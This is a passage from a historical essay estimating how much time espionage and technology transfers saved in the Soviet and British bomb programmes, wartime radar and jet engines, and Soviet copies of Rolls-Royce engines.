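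The reactor that made the plutonium needed 150 tonnes of uranium and 365 tonnes of graphite, and making the graphite pure enough was a major challenge. The reactor stood in the southern Urals, in a pit 40 metres deep. The site employed 45,000 workers in addition to prisoners, who numbered more than 20,000 in late 1947 according to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*. By 1951, according to official figures that Holloway cites, over 600,000 people were working for the nuclear programme in one way or another. About 300,000 of them were prospecting for uranium or mining it, and another 200,000 worked in construction.

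The reactor started on 10 June 1948, and its first used fuel reached the processing plant on 22 December. The plant's method for purifying plutonium then performed more than a thousand times worse than its designers had predicted, and the chemists had to develop a new one with university laboratory equipment and no shielding. At the end of March 1949 they had their first piece of plutonium metal, which weighed 8.7 grams. Only 40 percent of the metal survived the next stage, shaping.

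The chemist Liya Sokhina brushed up plutonium dust from the rafters after fires, without gloves or a mask. In 1949 nearly a third of the workers at the processing plant received radiation doses of at least 100 rads, twenty times what American rules later allowed in a year. Stalin's government accepted this harm for the sake of speed. Sokhina told the Dubna conference that American secrets had helped, but that Soviet scientists had to do the dangerous work of producing plutonium themselves.

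The spies helped with this stage in at least one way, by warning Kurchatov that the by-products of fission build up inside a reactor and can shut it down, a problem that had surprised the Americans. The Soviet reactor had enough margin to overcome it. If nobody had expected the problem, it might have delayed the programme's slowest step by months, more time than a better description of the bomb could have saved at that point.

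### German uranium and the Smyth Report

Uranium captured in Germany probably helped more with the slowest step than most of the stolen papers did. Five tonnes of uranium was too little for even an experimental reactor. The German hoard let Kurchatov's laboratory start building one at once, and the reactor first ran on 25 December 1946. Speakers at Dubna put the hoard at 45 tonnes of uranium, about half the amount in the oxide Holloway describes, but like Kurchatov they estimated that it saved a year.

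The hoard may have brought the test forward by less than a year. The production reactor needed more than three times as much uranium as speakers at Dubna said the hoard contained, so it had to wait for newly mined uranium. But the experimental reactor gave the engineers practice before they built the production reactor. The hoard would have saved the full year only if they could not have started the production reactor safely without that practice.

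German specialists contributed to the same step. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how Nikolaus Riehl's team produced uranium metal at Elektrostal, a town near Moscow. Other Germans worked on enrichment by the Black Sea, but their results came too late for the first bomb. The secret police kept the Germans away from weapons design because most of them would eventually go home and talk. Riehl's experience of making uranium metal in industrial quantities was probably more useful than anything the Germans knew about bombs. Steury, who worked on the CIA's history staff, suggests that these men gave the Soviet programme a considerable start, partly because Germany had been on the verge of a bomb in 1945. Holloway's account of the German project makes it hard to believe that Germany was so close. The project had perhaps 1,000 people, and Werner Heisenberg, its leading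 physicist, was still unclear about how much uranium a bomb needed when he heard the news of Hiroshima.

The United States itself published some of the most useful information. A few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released a history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, wanted a careful account that would show its scientists what they could now discuss in public. By the end of 1945, the Soviets had printed tens of thousands of copies in Russian, and scientists on the Soviet bomb project used the book as a textbook.

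Fuchs and other agents had already given the leading Soviet physicists much more information than the Smyth Report contained. But Kurchatov could show stolen papers to very few people, while anyone could read the report. It was probably most useful to the thousands of engineers and chemists who joined the Soviet project after August 1945 and needed to know what they were working on. Anyone estimating how long the Soviet Union would have taken to build a bomb without spies has to assume that it would still have had the report.

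### Why American forecasts pointed to 1953

American intelligence had predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and its analysts moved towards the later year as they learned more. In December 1947 they doubted that the Soviet Union could have a bomb before 1953. By July 1948 they named mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

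The forecast rested mainly on an estimate of the Soviet uranium supply. CIA analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, and believed that Western export controls were leaving Soviet plants short of equipment. But in early 1947 a source at a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that the plant was producing 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviet Union, while the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only likely use for that much calcium was making uranium metal, and it was enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union could not possibly have enough ore for that, and they kept their estimate.

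CIA analysts assumed that the supply of uranium ore limited the pace of the Soviet program, so they concluded that neither spies nor German scientists could have sped it up. Steury notes that the CIA held this view of espionage until at least July 1950, several months after Fuchs had confessed. The conclusion followed from the assumption about ore, but that assumption was wrong.

If the spies were responsible for the whole gap between a forecast of mid-1953 and the actual test, they saved the Soviet Union about four years. A dissertation by Houghton finds that the Soviet Union took half the time American intelligence had predicted. But the estimate depends on which forecast is used. Gordin reports that the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted in 1946 that another country would need five years to build a bomb, in which case the spies would have saved about two years. Groves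 told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years if it worked in secret, and by his forecast the spies would have saved more than a decade. The two forecasts differ so much because Bethe and Seitz viewed Soviet industry differently from Groves.

A forecast of the first Soviet bomb could be months off even without any spying. According to a CIA report of June 1947, the Soviet Union might already have a small experimental reactor running. The report's worst case assumed that the Soviets would progress from there as quickly as the Americans had, which made January 1950 the earliest possible date for a bomb. The reactor had in fact been running since December 1946. The Americans had taken thirty-one and a half months to get from their first reactor to their first test, and the same interval from the true Soviet start ends in early August 1949, three weeks before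 the actual test. Most of the error in the worst-case forecast therefore came from not knowing when the reactor had started.

### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union started its first reactor four years and three weeks after the United States did, and tested its first bomb four years and six weeks after. Almost all of the Soviet lag therefore arose before the first reactor ran, and from then on the programme moved at about the American pace. It had an American design, but also a ruined economy and poor ore, and the dates cannot show how far the design made up for those disadvantages.

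People who took part in the programme, and those who have studied it, give very different answers.

| Who | Time saved | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Holloway, as reported by Carnegie Quarterly | 16 to 40 months, since a bomb was possible by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence | Soviet nuclear physics was already advanced in 1939–41 |
| Rhodes | Two years | Spies revealed the plutonium route in 1943 and not 1945 |
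| Wellerstein | Too hard to quantify | Soviet scientists redid the work, and most of the effort went into nuclear material |
| Gordin | No figure | Uranium and industry caused most of the delay |
| Barkovsky, as reported by Reed and Kramish | Some, but no figure | Intelligence was useful only to scientists able to interpret it |
| CIA analysts until 1950, as reported by Steury | None | The lack of good ore cancelled any benefit |

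In 1994, the Federation of American Scientists also mentioned a saving of about two years, but attributed it only to "some estimates". Repeating the figure without naming a source makes it look better supported than it is.

Some of the witnesses had reputations to defend. Russian scientists and intelligence officers fought bitterly in the 1990s over who deserved credit for the bomb, as Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, and his colleague Smirnov rejected the claim that spies rather than physicists had produced it. Khariton also wrote that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs, which counts for more because it went against his interest. Barkovsky, a career intelligence officer, made a similar concession when he told the Dubna conference that Soviet scientists had solved the scientific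 problems, but he was speaking to an audience of those scientists.

The programme's dates allow a rough check of these estimates. Khariton's weapons laboratory opened in the spring of 1946, about 38 months before there was enough plutonium for a bomb. Los Alamos had taken 27 months from its opening to its first test. If Khariton's laboratory could have designed a bomb unaided within 38 months, the stolen design saved no time, because the laboratory would still have had to wait for the plutonium. If it had needed twice as long as Los Alamos, it would have finished in about October 1950, and the stolen design saved about 14 months.

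Without the American design, Soviet designers might have taken either more or less time than Los Alamos did. Los Alamos had an extraordinary collection of physicists and far more equipment, but Soviet designers would have known from Hiroshima and Nagasaki that a bomb worked, and would have had the Smyth Report to guide them. Their own improved bomb came two years after their first test, but this is weak evidence of how long they would have taken without the American design, because they were aiming for something better and had learned from the copy.

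Stalin's use of terror and forced labour made the stolen design more valuable. Gordin argues that state terror could speed up mining and construction but not physics. Forced labour therefore made plutonium available sooner, and without the American papers, the designers would have been more likely to delay the test. If the plutonium had not been ready until 1951, they would have had two more years to develop their own design.

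The early news about plutonium probably saved the Soviet Union less time than Rhodes suggests. Until the Smyth Report made the plutonium route to a bomb public, the Soviet project was tiny and the country had too little uranium to build a reactor. The news did let Kurchatov's staff study reactors and graphite in advance, and they began designing the production reactor in the spring of 1945, a few months before they could have read about plutonium in the Smyth Report.

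Espionage probably saved the Soviet Union no more than two or three years. The country had highly enriched uranium in 1951, so it could probably have built the simpler uranium bomb that year or the next, even if its plutonium design had failed. This fits Holloway's date of 1951 or 1952. The saving could have been larger, though, because Fuchs also told Moscow about enrichment, which might have come later without him.

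A saving of one to two years is therefore possible but on the high side, and the dates also fit a saving of a few months. The saving looks even smaller if having the bomb means having a factory that can produce weapons. The Soviet Union completed its factory only in December 1951, when Khariton accepted the first three bombs made there. They were copies of the American design, and the better Soviet design had passed its test three months earlier.

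### The hydrogen bomb

Fuchs also passed on American work on the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion. In April 1946 he attended a secret conference at Los Alamos on a design by the physicist Edward Teller, and the Soviet leadership received his account of it in 1948. When Fuchs confessed in January 1950, many Americans concluded that he had given the Soviet Union a head start.

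Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, disagreed. He wrote a secret history in 1952, part of which Hirsch and Mathews obtained for *The H-Bomb* (1990). In it, he explained that calculations made in 1950 had shown every important point of the 1946 programme to be wrong. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find the working principle until early 1951, long after Fuchs had left. If Soviet scientists had followed Fuchs's information, Bethe wrote, they would have wasted a great deal of effort. Teller replied that they could have reached the right design by modifying the early ideas, and he feared that Fuchs had disclosed one idea that later became part of it.

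Evidence from Soviet archives has since supported Bethe on the main point and Teller on a smaller one. German Goncharov, a Russian weapons scientist with access to papers closed to foreigners, found that Fuchs had passed on the idea that worried Teller. But Soviet scientists did not see how to use it, and neither did Teller or Ulam before 1951. The Soviets worked on Teller's original design until early 1954 without success.

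In 1948 the Soviet government set up two groups to study the hydrogen bomb. Because of Beria's secrecy, only Zeldovich's group received the intelligence from Fuchs. The other group included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov, who came up with a different design, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. It could not produce the almost unlimited power that Teller wanted, but it worked, while the group with the stolen papers was still working on a design that would not. This comparison of two groups proves little, since Sakharov was exceptionally gifted, but it does show that stolen research can delay a follower when the leader is mistaken.

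Hirsch and Mathews suggested that a skilled Soviet laboratory could also have learned the principle by analysing debris from the first full American hydrogen bomb test, in November 1952. Bethe told them that the three years between this test and its Soviet equivalent were about what he would expect if Soviet scientists had done so. Documents released later make this unlikely. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Soviet officials were not sure the 1952 test had involved fusion. The American tests of spring 1954 convinced Soviet scientists that a much more powerful bomb was possible, and Sakharov, Zeldovich and their colleagues then found the working principle themselves. In asking permission to test it in November 1955, Kurchatov and Khariton wrote that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of the same idea, but that the size of the American explosions made it probable.

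## What Britain gave the United States in 1940–41, and what stopped in 1946

A follower helped by an ally can ask what the documents mean, which Kurchatov could not do with the stolen papers. In September 1940 Britain gave the United States, which was still neutral, many of its military secrets. Six months later American scientists were flying a kind of radar whose key component they had lacked before Britain's help.

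### Why Britain offered its secrets

Early in 1940, Sir Henry Tizard, the chief scientific adviser to Britain's Air Ministry, suggested that Britain disclose its secrets in return for American help with technology and production. Winston Churchill was sceptical. Oliver (1996), reviewing *Top Secret Exchange*, David Zimmerman's history of the Tizard mission, writes that many influential people in Britain believed German intelligence could easily read American secrets and doubted that American know-how would help Britain much. The fall of France in June weakened these objections, and Churchill gave his final approval on 9 August.

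Tizard flew out five days later. Most of his team followed by ship with a black metal box. *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada* (Redhead, 2001) lists the box's contents as manuals, circuit diagrams, blueprints, films and one experimental radio tube, the cavity magnetron. The team also planned to brief the Americans on jet engines and rockets.

Some of what Britain gave the United States in those years came after the Tizard Mission, although people sometimes credit the mission with all of it. The MAUD Report on the atomic bomb did not exist until the summer of 1941, and the first British jet engine crossed the Atlantic that autumn. Grant (2024), in *The Cavity Magnetron designs which enabled WW 2 microwave radar*, says that the mission carried an earlier memo from Birmingham on how much material a bomb would need, but Redhead's list doesn't include it. If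 the Americans received the memo in 1940, it had little effect on them.

### What American radar lacked

Radar sends out short bursts of radio waves and times their echoes. For an antenna of a given size, the width of the beam is proportional to the wavelength. The first American airborne radar to use 10-centimetre waves had a dish 30 inches across and a beam 10 degrees wide. At 1.5 metres, the wavelength of Britain's existing airborne radar, a beam that narrow would have needed a dish more than 37 feet across. Aircraft using the 1.5-metre radar therefore carried small antennas with very broad beams, and the echo from the ground hid any target further away than the aircraft's height above the ground.

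The United States had developed radar at longer wavelengths on its own. By November 1939 the Army had a ground set that could detect bombers more than 100 miles away, according to *Radar*, a 1945 report by the US government's Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy. The Army had also tried microwaves, the shortest radio waves. In 1934 its researchers detected a ship half a mile away using a tube that produced about 2.5 watts at a wavelength of 9 centimetres. They gave up two years later because no available tube was powerful enough, as Brittain (1985) explains in *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age*.

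Alfred Loomis, a rich financier with his own laboratory, led a government committee that looked again in 1940 for a suitable source of short radio waves and found none. American naval officers told the British visitors that their own short-wave tubes produced only 10 watts, while the magnetron in the black box produced 10,000. The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of the distance, so an otherwise identical radar with a thousand times the power can detect a target about 5.6 times as far away.

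### How the magnetron worked

In a magnetron, a magnetic field makes electrons circle around a heated rod, the cathode. John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, surrounded the cathode with a copper block with six cavities drilled into it. As the electrons sweep past the openings, the cavities resonate, much as a bottle does when someone blows across its neck. The size of the cavities sets the wavelength. On 21 February 1940 their prototype produced 400 watts at a wavelength of 9.8 centimetres. It was a laboratory device, with joints of sealing wax, a vacuum pump that had to run constantly and a large electromagnet.

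Eric Megaw's group at GEC, a British company unconnected with the American General Electric, turned the cavity magnetron into a device an aircraft could carry. They sealed the tube, ran it in short pulses at very high voltage, and within weeks reduced the magnet from 50 pounds to 6.

They also had foreign help. In early May 1940, days before Germany attacked France, the French engineer Maurice Ponte brought them a French magnetron with a large oxide-coated cathode. It showed that such a cathode could survive being struck by electrons, which engineers had believed would destroy it. With a similar cathode, GEC's magnetron produced 5 kilowatts by 1 July, and an eight-cavity version produced about 10 in August. Britain's lead therefore owed something to a gift from its ally France.

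### From the demonstration to radar in service

The British showed Loomis the magnetron on 19 September and brought the drawings to his house nine days later. On 6 October they switched it on at Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey. It produced 10 to 15 kilowatts, at least five times the power of the tubes in the radar Bell was then developing, and operated at more than four times their frequency.

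Bell's engineers then X-rayed the tube and found eight cavities, although the drawings showed six. They suspected a trick. Somebody telephoned Megaw, who was puzzled at first, then remembered that he had changed the design and forgotten to have the drawings revised. The story comes from Edward Bowen, the mission's radar expert, who published it about half a century later. *The development of E1189 magnetron* warns that parts of his account probably rest on other people's faded memories. If the story is accurate, a phone call settled a question that might have delayed a team working from stolen drawings for weeks.

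Bell had made several copies of the magnetron by mid-November. By 2 December it had delivered five to the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which the government had set up that autumn because of the magnetron. A Canadian factory with no experience of such tubes produced satisfactory copies in early February 1941, a little over three months after the mission left the original in Canada.

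In December 1940 the Radiation Laboratory had a primitive radar on an MIT roof, and on 7 February 1941 it detected an aircraft two miles away. In March the laboratory put a set into a bomber, with Bowen on board, and detected ships at ten miles and a submarine at four. Grant dates British flight trials of magnetron radar to the same month. By that measure, the American lag had almost disappeared half a year after Loomis first saw the magnetron.

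Britain put the new radar into service first. A British warship was testing a set at sea in March 1941, and British night fighters carried magnetron radar from early 1942. H2S, Britain's radar for bombing through cloud, entered service in 1943. Its American equivalent, H2X, followed that October (Griffiths 2019, *The History Column*). H2X used 3-centimetre waves instead of the 10-centimetre waves of the first H2S sets, so it gave a sharper picture from an antenna of the same size.

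The British also kept sending improvements. In 1941 James Sayers at Birmingham found that connecting alternate segments of the copper block made the magnetron steadier and raised its efficiency, in one comparison from 12 to 55 percent. Mark Oliphant, the head of the Birmingham laboratory, was in the United States at the time and told the Americans. They immediately applied the change to every magnetron in production.

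The United States added money, staff and manufacturing on a scale Britain could not afford. At its peak in 1945, the Radiation Laboratory had 3,500 employees and spent almost $4 million a month, according to its successor, MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Redhead puts wartime production in the United States and Canada at well over a million magnetrons.

### Was it worth two years?

The only figure for the time saved comes from Loomis. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that Loomis had told him the United States could now start "two years ahead of where we were". The magazine writer Mark Carlson quotes Loomis as saying "at least two years", which is probably the same estimate.

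Other well-known judgements are qualitative. James Phinney Baxter, the official historian of American wartime science, called the magnetron the most valuable cargo ever brought to American shores. Zimmerman argues that the mission was vital to the Allied war effort, though Oliver doubts some of his wider claims.

Loomis was well placed to judge because he had just surveyed every available microwave source. But he spoke while the excitement was fresh, he wanted a large American programme, and he could not know what American engineers would have invented next. Birmingham and GEC had taken less than a year to get from a research contract to a 10-kilowatt tube. An American team given the same task in the summer of 1940 might have done as well, in which case the gift saved about nine months. Or it might have spent years improving other kinds of tube, as most of Randall and Boot's colleagues were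 doing. Mike Diprose, in the Defence Electronics History Society's *Transmission Lines* (2017), thinks a long delay highly likely but calls this conjecture. Two years is a reasonable guess within a wide range.

It applies only to microwave radar. The Americans already had good radar at longer wavelengths, and some of it was more advanced than Britain's.

### The same idea in other countries

Others built cavity magnetrons before Randall and Boot. In Leningrad, N. F. Alekseev and D. E. Malairov had a four-cavity magnetron in 1937 that produced about 300 watts at 9 centimetres. In Japan, engineers working with the navy had an eight-cavity magnetron in 1939 that produced 500 watts at 10 centimetres, more than the Birmingham device produced ten months later. A. L. Samuel, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, had filed a patent on a four-cavity magnetron in 1934, and he was among the five Bell experts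 who met the British three days before the test.

None of these became a powerful radar tube as quickly as the British one. The Soviet magnetron does not seem to have gone into any radar. Japanese engineers had not thought of using pulses for radar until May 1941, when a military delegation in Germany heard about British radar. When they pulsed their own magnetron, it produced 6 kilowatts, and the navy put it into a radar. But the Japanese army and navy cooperated badly and had no central laboratory like the one at MIT. A later, better design never went into mass production because Japan was short of magnet material and factories.

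Germany had access to the published Soviet work, and in February 1943 it also captured a British magnetron from a bomber that crashed near Rotterdam. In *A secret report by Hackenberg on the cavity magnetron*, the astronomer Bernard Lovell, who had worked on the H2S radar, recalls that a German engineer's report on the wreck described the magnetron as a copy of a Russian patent. Lovell thought that getting a magnetron to run on a bench was only part of the achievement, and that GEC's engineering had made the difference. German engineers copied the captured tube quickly, but by then the Allies had been developing microwave radar for three years.

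The idea of drilling cavities in a copper block was therefore worth little by itself. Bell had held a version of it for six years. The Americans lacked a compact tube that worked at high power in pulses, and they received one just as their government was ready to spend heavily on using it.

### Whittle's engine at General Electric

Britain's jet engine helped the United States fly its first jet quickly, but turning the technology into a weapon took longer. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a jet engine patent in 1930 and first ran an engine in April 1937. General Henry Arnold, the head of the US Army Air Corps, heard of the British work in September 1940. He had an expert committee look into jet propulsion, and it began with rockets and turbines combined with propellers or fans. Negrel (1989), in *Missed Opportunities*, blames the US government's aeronautics agency for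 the country's late start, because it ran its research through committees and concentrated on improving existing technology.

In April 1941 Arnold went to England and saw Whittle's aircraft taxiing. The aircraft made its first official flight on 15 May. On 1 October, Britain delivered an engine and the drawings of a more advanced one to General Electric, according to the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum. The engine was an early one, not fit for regular flight. Arnold chose General Electric because it already made turbosuperchargers, which use a turbine in the exhaust to force more air into a piston engine. The company therefore knew much of what it needed to know about compressors and turbines.

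GE's version, the I-A, ran in the spring of 1942. GE Aerospace's *The turbojet engine that launched the U.S., GE into the jet age* (2017) dates the run to 18 March, and Mass Moments' *G.E. Engineers Test Jet Engine* dates it to 18 April. The engine stalled in early tests, and the engineers had to redesign the compressor. Whittle came to the factory in Massachusetts for several weeks that year, under a false name. On 2 October 1942, a year and a day after the delivery, two I-A engines powered the first official flight of the Bell XP-59A, the first American jet.

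Whittle took four years to get from his first engine run to a flight, but much of that delay came from a lack of money. *Lighting the Flame* (Young, 2002) describes how his backers had raised about $30,000 by March 1937 and how he rebuilt his engine three times from leftover parts. Hans von Ohain in Germany is a fairer comparison because he had a rich manufacturer behind him. He ran his first engine about a month before Whittle and had an aircraft in the air about 29 months later, on 27 August 1939. If an American team would have taken as long to get from its own first engine to a flight, Whittle's engine saved it 17 months, plus the time needed to build that first engine.

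Comparing the I-A with a jet engine that the American company Westinghouse designed itself gives a smaller estimate of the time saved. Westinghouse ran its engine in March 1943, about a year after the I-A. But it started work after British and German progress had made jets a priority in Washington, so it also had some help from abroad.

The XP-59A was disappointing. Each engine gave 1,250 pounds of thrust, and the production version reached little more than 410 miles an hour. It was slower than the best American propeller fighters and never saw combat. The prototype of the Lockheed Shooting Star flew in January 1944 on another British engine. A version powered by General Electric's third engine model, which gave 4,000 pounds of thrust, flew that June, and the Shooting Star became the first successful American jet.

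The United States flew a jet 12 months after receiving Whittle's engine but took 32 months to get a useful one. The useful jet took longer partly because General Electric's engineers had learned from an early British engine and had to work out for themselves how to get more than three times the thrust of the I-A. Germany, without British help, was using jets in combat by the autumn of 1944.

### The MAUD Report in Washington

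In the summer of 1941 Britain also gave the United States the MAUD Report, which was far more confident that a bomb could be built than American reviews had been that spring. Those reviews had treated a bomb as a distant possibility and focused more on nuclear power.

The report had little effect at first. When Oliphant came to the United States in August, mainly to discuss radar, he found that Lyman Briggs, chairman of the American uranium committee, had put the British papers in his safe without showing them to the other members. Oliphant then visited American physicists, including Ernest Lawrence in California, and urged them to press for a bomb. On 3 October the chairman of the MAUD committee gave the final report to James Conant, one of the leaders of American wartime research. Six days later Vannevar Bush, the head of that research, described its conclusions to President Roosevelt,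 who told him to find out whether the United States could build a bomb and what it would cost.

Moscow received the full report that same month but was much slower to act. The United States was not yet at war and had far more industry to spare. Its officials also had less reason than Beria to suspect a trap, because American scientists could question Oliphant in person.

The report probably brought the American decision forward by months, though nobody can say how many. An American scientific review in November reached similar conclusions, and Lawrence and others were already impatient with Briggs. Without the British, the American government might have made the same decision in the winter of 1941–42, or it might have taken longer. Even a few months' delay could have mattered, because the United States finished its first bombs only weeks before Japan surrendered.

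### Why Britain tested after the Soviet Union

The United States soon had the larger atomic programme, and in early 1943 it restricted what it told the British. Churchill and Roosevelt restored cooperation in August with the secret Quebec Agreement. About two dozen scientists from Britain then went to Los Alamos, among them William Penney, who later led the design of the British bomb, and Fuchs. The agreement did not give the British access to everything, and their scientists did not work at Hanford, for example, the Washington State site where American reactors made plutonium.

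On 1 August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it. The act prohibited the government from giving information about nuclear weapons to any other country. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement when they voted. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own bomb. Britain tested one off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952.

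The British test came 37 months after the first Soviet test, even though Britain had legitimately learned much of what Soviet agents had to steal. Fuchs helped both countries. He returned to Britain in 1946 and advised Penney's designers until shortly before his confession. A comparison of the two programmes shows that design knowledge did not determine the date of the British test.

| Step | Soviet Union | Britain | Britain later by |
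|---|---|---|---|
| Government approves a full programme (Soviet Union) or a plutonium reactor (Britain) | August 1945 | December 1945 | 4 months |
| First production reactor starts | June 1948 | October 1950 | 28 months |
| First plutonium metal | March 1949 | March 1952 | 36 months |
| First test | August 1949 | October 1952 | 37 months |

Almost all of the difference had arisen by the time Britain had its first piece of plutonium, most of it before the reactor ran. Plutonium was the bottleneck in Britain, as it had been in the Soviet Union, so a better description of the American bomb would not have let Penney's team test much earlier. Even in 1952, the team had to add some Canadian plutonium to Britain's own.

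Britain took a long time to get a reactor because it started building late and the programme had to compete for steel and engineers with exports and the repair of bombed cities. Builders began work at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, only in September 1947, 21 months after the government had approved a reactor. A British government also could not have saved time by using forced labour or exposing workers to Soviet radiation doses. Ore was not the main difficulty, because Britain had a share of the rich uranium from the Belgian Congo.

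British engineers also had to design much of their own plant. The Hanford reactors were water-cooled, and British engineers feared that such a reactor could run out of control if the water failed. They had no site as remote as Hanford, so they chose air cooling. They also had to develop their own process for separating plutonium from used fuel. The McMahon Act probably did its greatest harm here, since American engineers could have answered many of the British questions. It's hard to say how much sooner Britain would have finished with those answers, because it would still have needed the steel and the workers.

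The United States resumed full cooperation on weapons only in 1958, after Britain had built and tested a hydrogen bomb by itself. Britain then stopped work on some of its own designs and began making a copy of an American one.

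## Jet engines sold to the Soviet Union and the aircraft built around them

General Electric received drawings along with Whittle's engine, and Whittle himself later spent several weeks with the company. When Britain sold 55 newer jet engines to the Soviet Union, it refused to sell the right to make them. Soviet factories copied them anyway, and the copies powered the MiG-15, a fighter that surprised American pilots over Korea in 1950. In 1953 the British government estimated that the sale had shortened Britain's lead by about two years.

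### Soviet jet engines in 1946

The first Soviet jets had German engines. The Red Army had captured Junkers Jumo 004 and BMW 003 engines, and Stalin ordered factories to copy both. Two fighters with these engines, the Yak-15 and the MiG-9, first flew on 24 April 1946, according to Placha Hetman's *Władimir Klimow RD-10 turbojet engine*. The Jumo copy gave about 2,200 pounds of thrust and needed an overhaul after 30 to 40 hours.

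The engines wore out quickly because their turbine blades spun at great speed in very hot gas, and few metals could withstand it. According to Sobolev and Khazanov's *Creation of the TV-2 (NK-12) Turboprop Engine*, the BMW engine with blades made from a Soviet substitute for the German alloy could run for 100 hours at its ordinary thrust, but no more than 25 at the higher thrust engineers were trying to get.

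The Soviet Union was also developing other engines. In November 1946 German engine specialists arrived at a plant on the Volga, where 662 Germans were working by 1947. One of their tasks was to finish the Jumo 012, a much more powerful engine that Junkers had begun during the war. A Soviet design, Arkhip Lyulka's TR-1, was unsuccessful.

### How Britain came to sell the engines

In the spring of 1946 Moscow asked to buy two models of Rolls-Royce jet engine, the Nene and the smaller Derwent, and the right to manufacture them. According to Grace's Guide's *Rolls-Royce Engines*, the Nene first ran in October 1944. It produced 5,000 pounds of thrust. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* says the order came with a threat that a refusal could further damage relations and end British hopes of buying Soviet timber.

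Britain was short of money and had offered to sell its warplanes to any country that could pay. The Air Ministry was not worried, and Rolls-Royce was confident of staying several steps ahead of any customer. According to Smithsonian magazine, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told Prime Minister Clement Attlee that Soviet copies could appear within three to five years, and he exclaimed "How mad we are!" when ministers discussed the sale. The government refused to sell the manufacturing rights and withheld the export licence for several months on security grounds, but gave way that autumn after more Soviet pressure. American officials were furious when they found out. Britain banned further exports of aircraft engines to the Soviet Union in March 1948.

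Britain sold the Soviet Union 25 Nene and 30 Derwent jet engines, according to figures that George Strauss, the minister responsible, gave Parliament (Hansard, 12 March 1951). Rolls-Royce had delivered all 55 by January 1948. Other published accounts give different numbers of Nenes. Flight International printed a figure of 35, while *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* (Placha Hetman, 2020) lists 15 but adds that other sources have 25. The figure of 15 probably leaves out the first ten Nenes, which the government approved in September 1946 before approving another 15 in March 1947 (Hansard, 22 November 1948).

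### How Soviet engineers copied them

In December 1946 a Soviet delegation toured the works of seven British companies. Its members included a metallurgist, the aircraft designer Artem Mikoyan, and Vladimir Klimov, who had just put the Jumo copy into production. They reported that German achievements were far more modest than British ones and praised the long life of the Rolls-Royce engines and a heat-resistant alloy called Nimonic 80. On 15 February 1947 the Soviet government secretly decided to copy the engines. According to Placha Hetman, the first ten Derwents left for Murmansk five weeks later.

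Soviet engineers redrew the parts in metric units, adapted them to their own production methods and analysed the metals. This went fairly quickly, but they had trouble replacing Nimonic 80, an alloy of nickel and chromium with some titanium and aluminium. A spinning turbine blade is under a heavy, steady pull, which slowly stretches the hot metal. Nimonic 80 resisted this stretching, called *creep*, unusually well. The Soviet substitute was strong enough at high temperatures but stretched much faster.

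The RD-500, the Soviet copy of the Derwent, was running by 31 December 1947. Its fuel burned unevenly and its combustion chambers cracked, partly because Soviet engineers had simplified the fuel system. They had fixed these problems by September 1948, when the engine passed a 100-hour test, but in service it rarely lasted 100 hours between overhauls. Inspectors rejected over 30 percent of the cast turbine blades, and blades that passed could stretch in use and damage the turbine. The labour needed to build one engine fell from 20,000 hours in 1947 to about 4,700 in March 1949.

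The Nene copy, the RD-45, had similar trouble at first. Klimov then enlarged its combustion chambers and turbine to make the VK-1, which gave about a fifth more thrust than the Nene. In 1951 General Hoyt Vandenberg told a secret Senate hearing that the improved copies were better than any jet engine the United States had.

The MiG-15 probably made its first flight on a Nene built in Britain, since even the smaller Derwent copy had barely begun to run.

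| Step | Date | Months after the first Derwents left Britain |
|---|---|---|
| First Derwents leave Britain | March 1947 | 0 |
| MiG-15 prototype flies | 30 December 1947 | 9 |
| Derwent copy passes its 100-hour test | September 1948 | 18 |
| MiG-15 in squadrons, Nene copy in mass production | By October 1949 | 31 |
| American crews meet the MiG-15 over Korea | November 1950 | 44 |

Bevin's warning was about right. A little over three years after the government approved the sale, Soviet factories were producing Nenes in quantity.

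George Wigg, a Labour member of Parliament, defended the sale in 1953 by saying that the real secret was the "know-how", which a buyer could not get from the engine. He was partly right, since the Soviets quickly built a working copy but had to learn for themselves how to make blades that lasted, as one would expect if much of a metallurgist's skill is tacit. Wigg did not mention that Klimov's staff had already learned to mass-produce a jet engine by copying the Jumo. A country without that experience would have got less from the same 55 engines.

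The Soviets may also have had the engines' documentation to work from. British ministers said that the drawings remained secret, but Placha Hetman writes that Soviet intelligence obtained the documentation. The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* also mentions technical documentation, but seems to imply that it came with the purchase. If Placha Hetman is right, espionage partly explains how quickly the Soviets copied the engines.

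### Where the estimate of two years came from

The estimate first came up in a party quarrel. Wigg asked the Conservative minister of supply, Duncan Sandys, about a rumour, repeated by a Conservative councillor, that improvements to British jet engines reached Soviet factories within a month. Sandys said it was untrue, but that in his opinion the previous Labour government's sale had cut Britain's technical lead in these engines by about two years (Hansard, 27 April 1953). His deputy, Austin Low, gave more detail that June. He said officials had estimated Britain's lead in 1946 at about five years, and that by 1949 it had shrunk to "three years or less in this type of engine" (Hansard, 23 June 1953).

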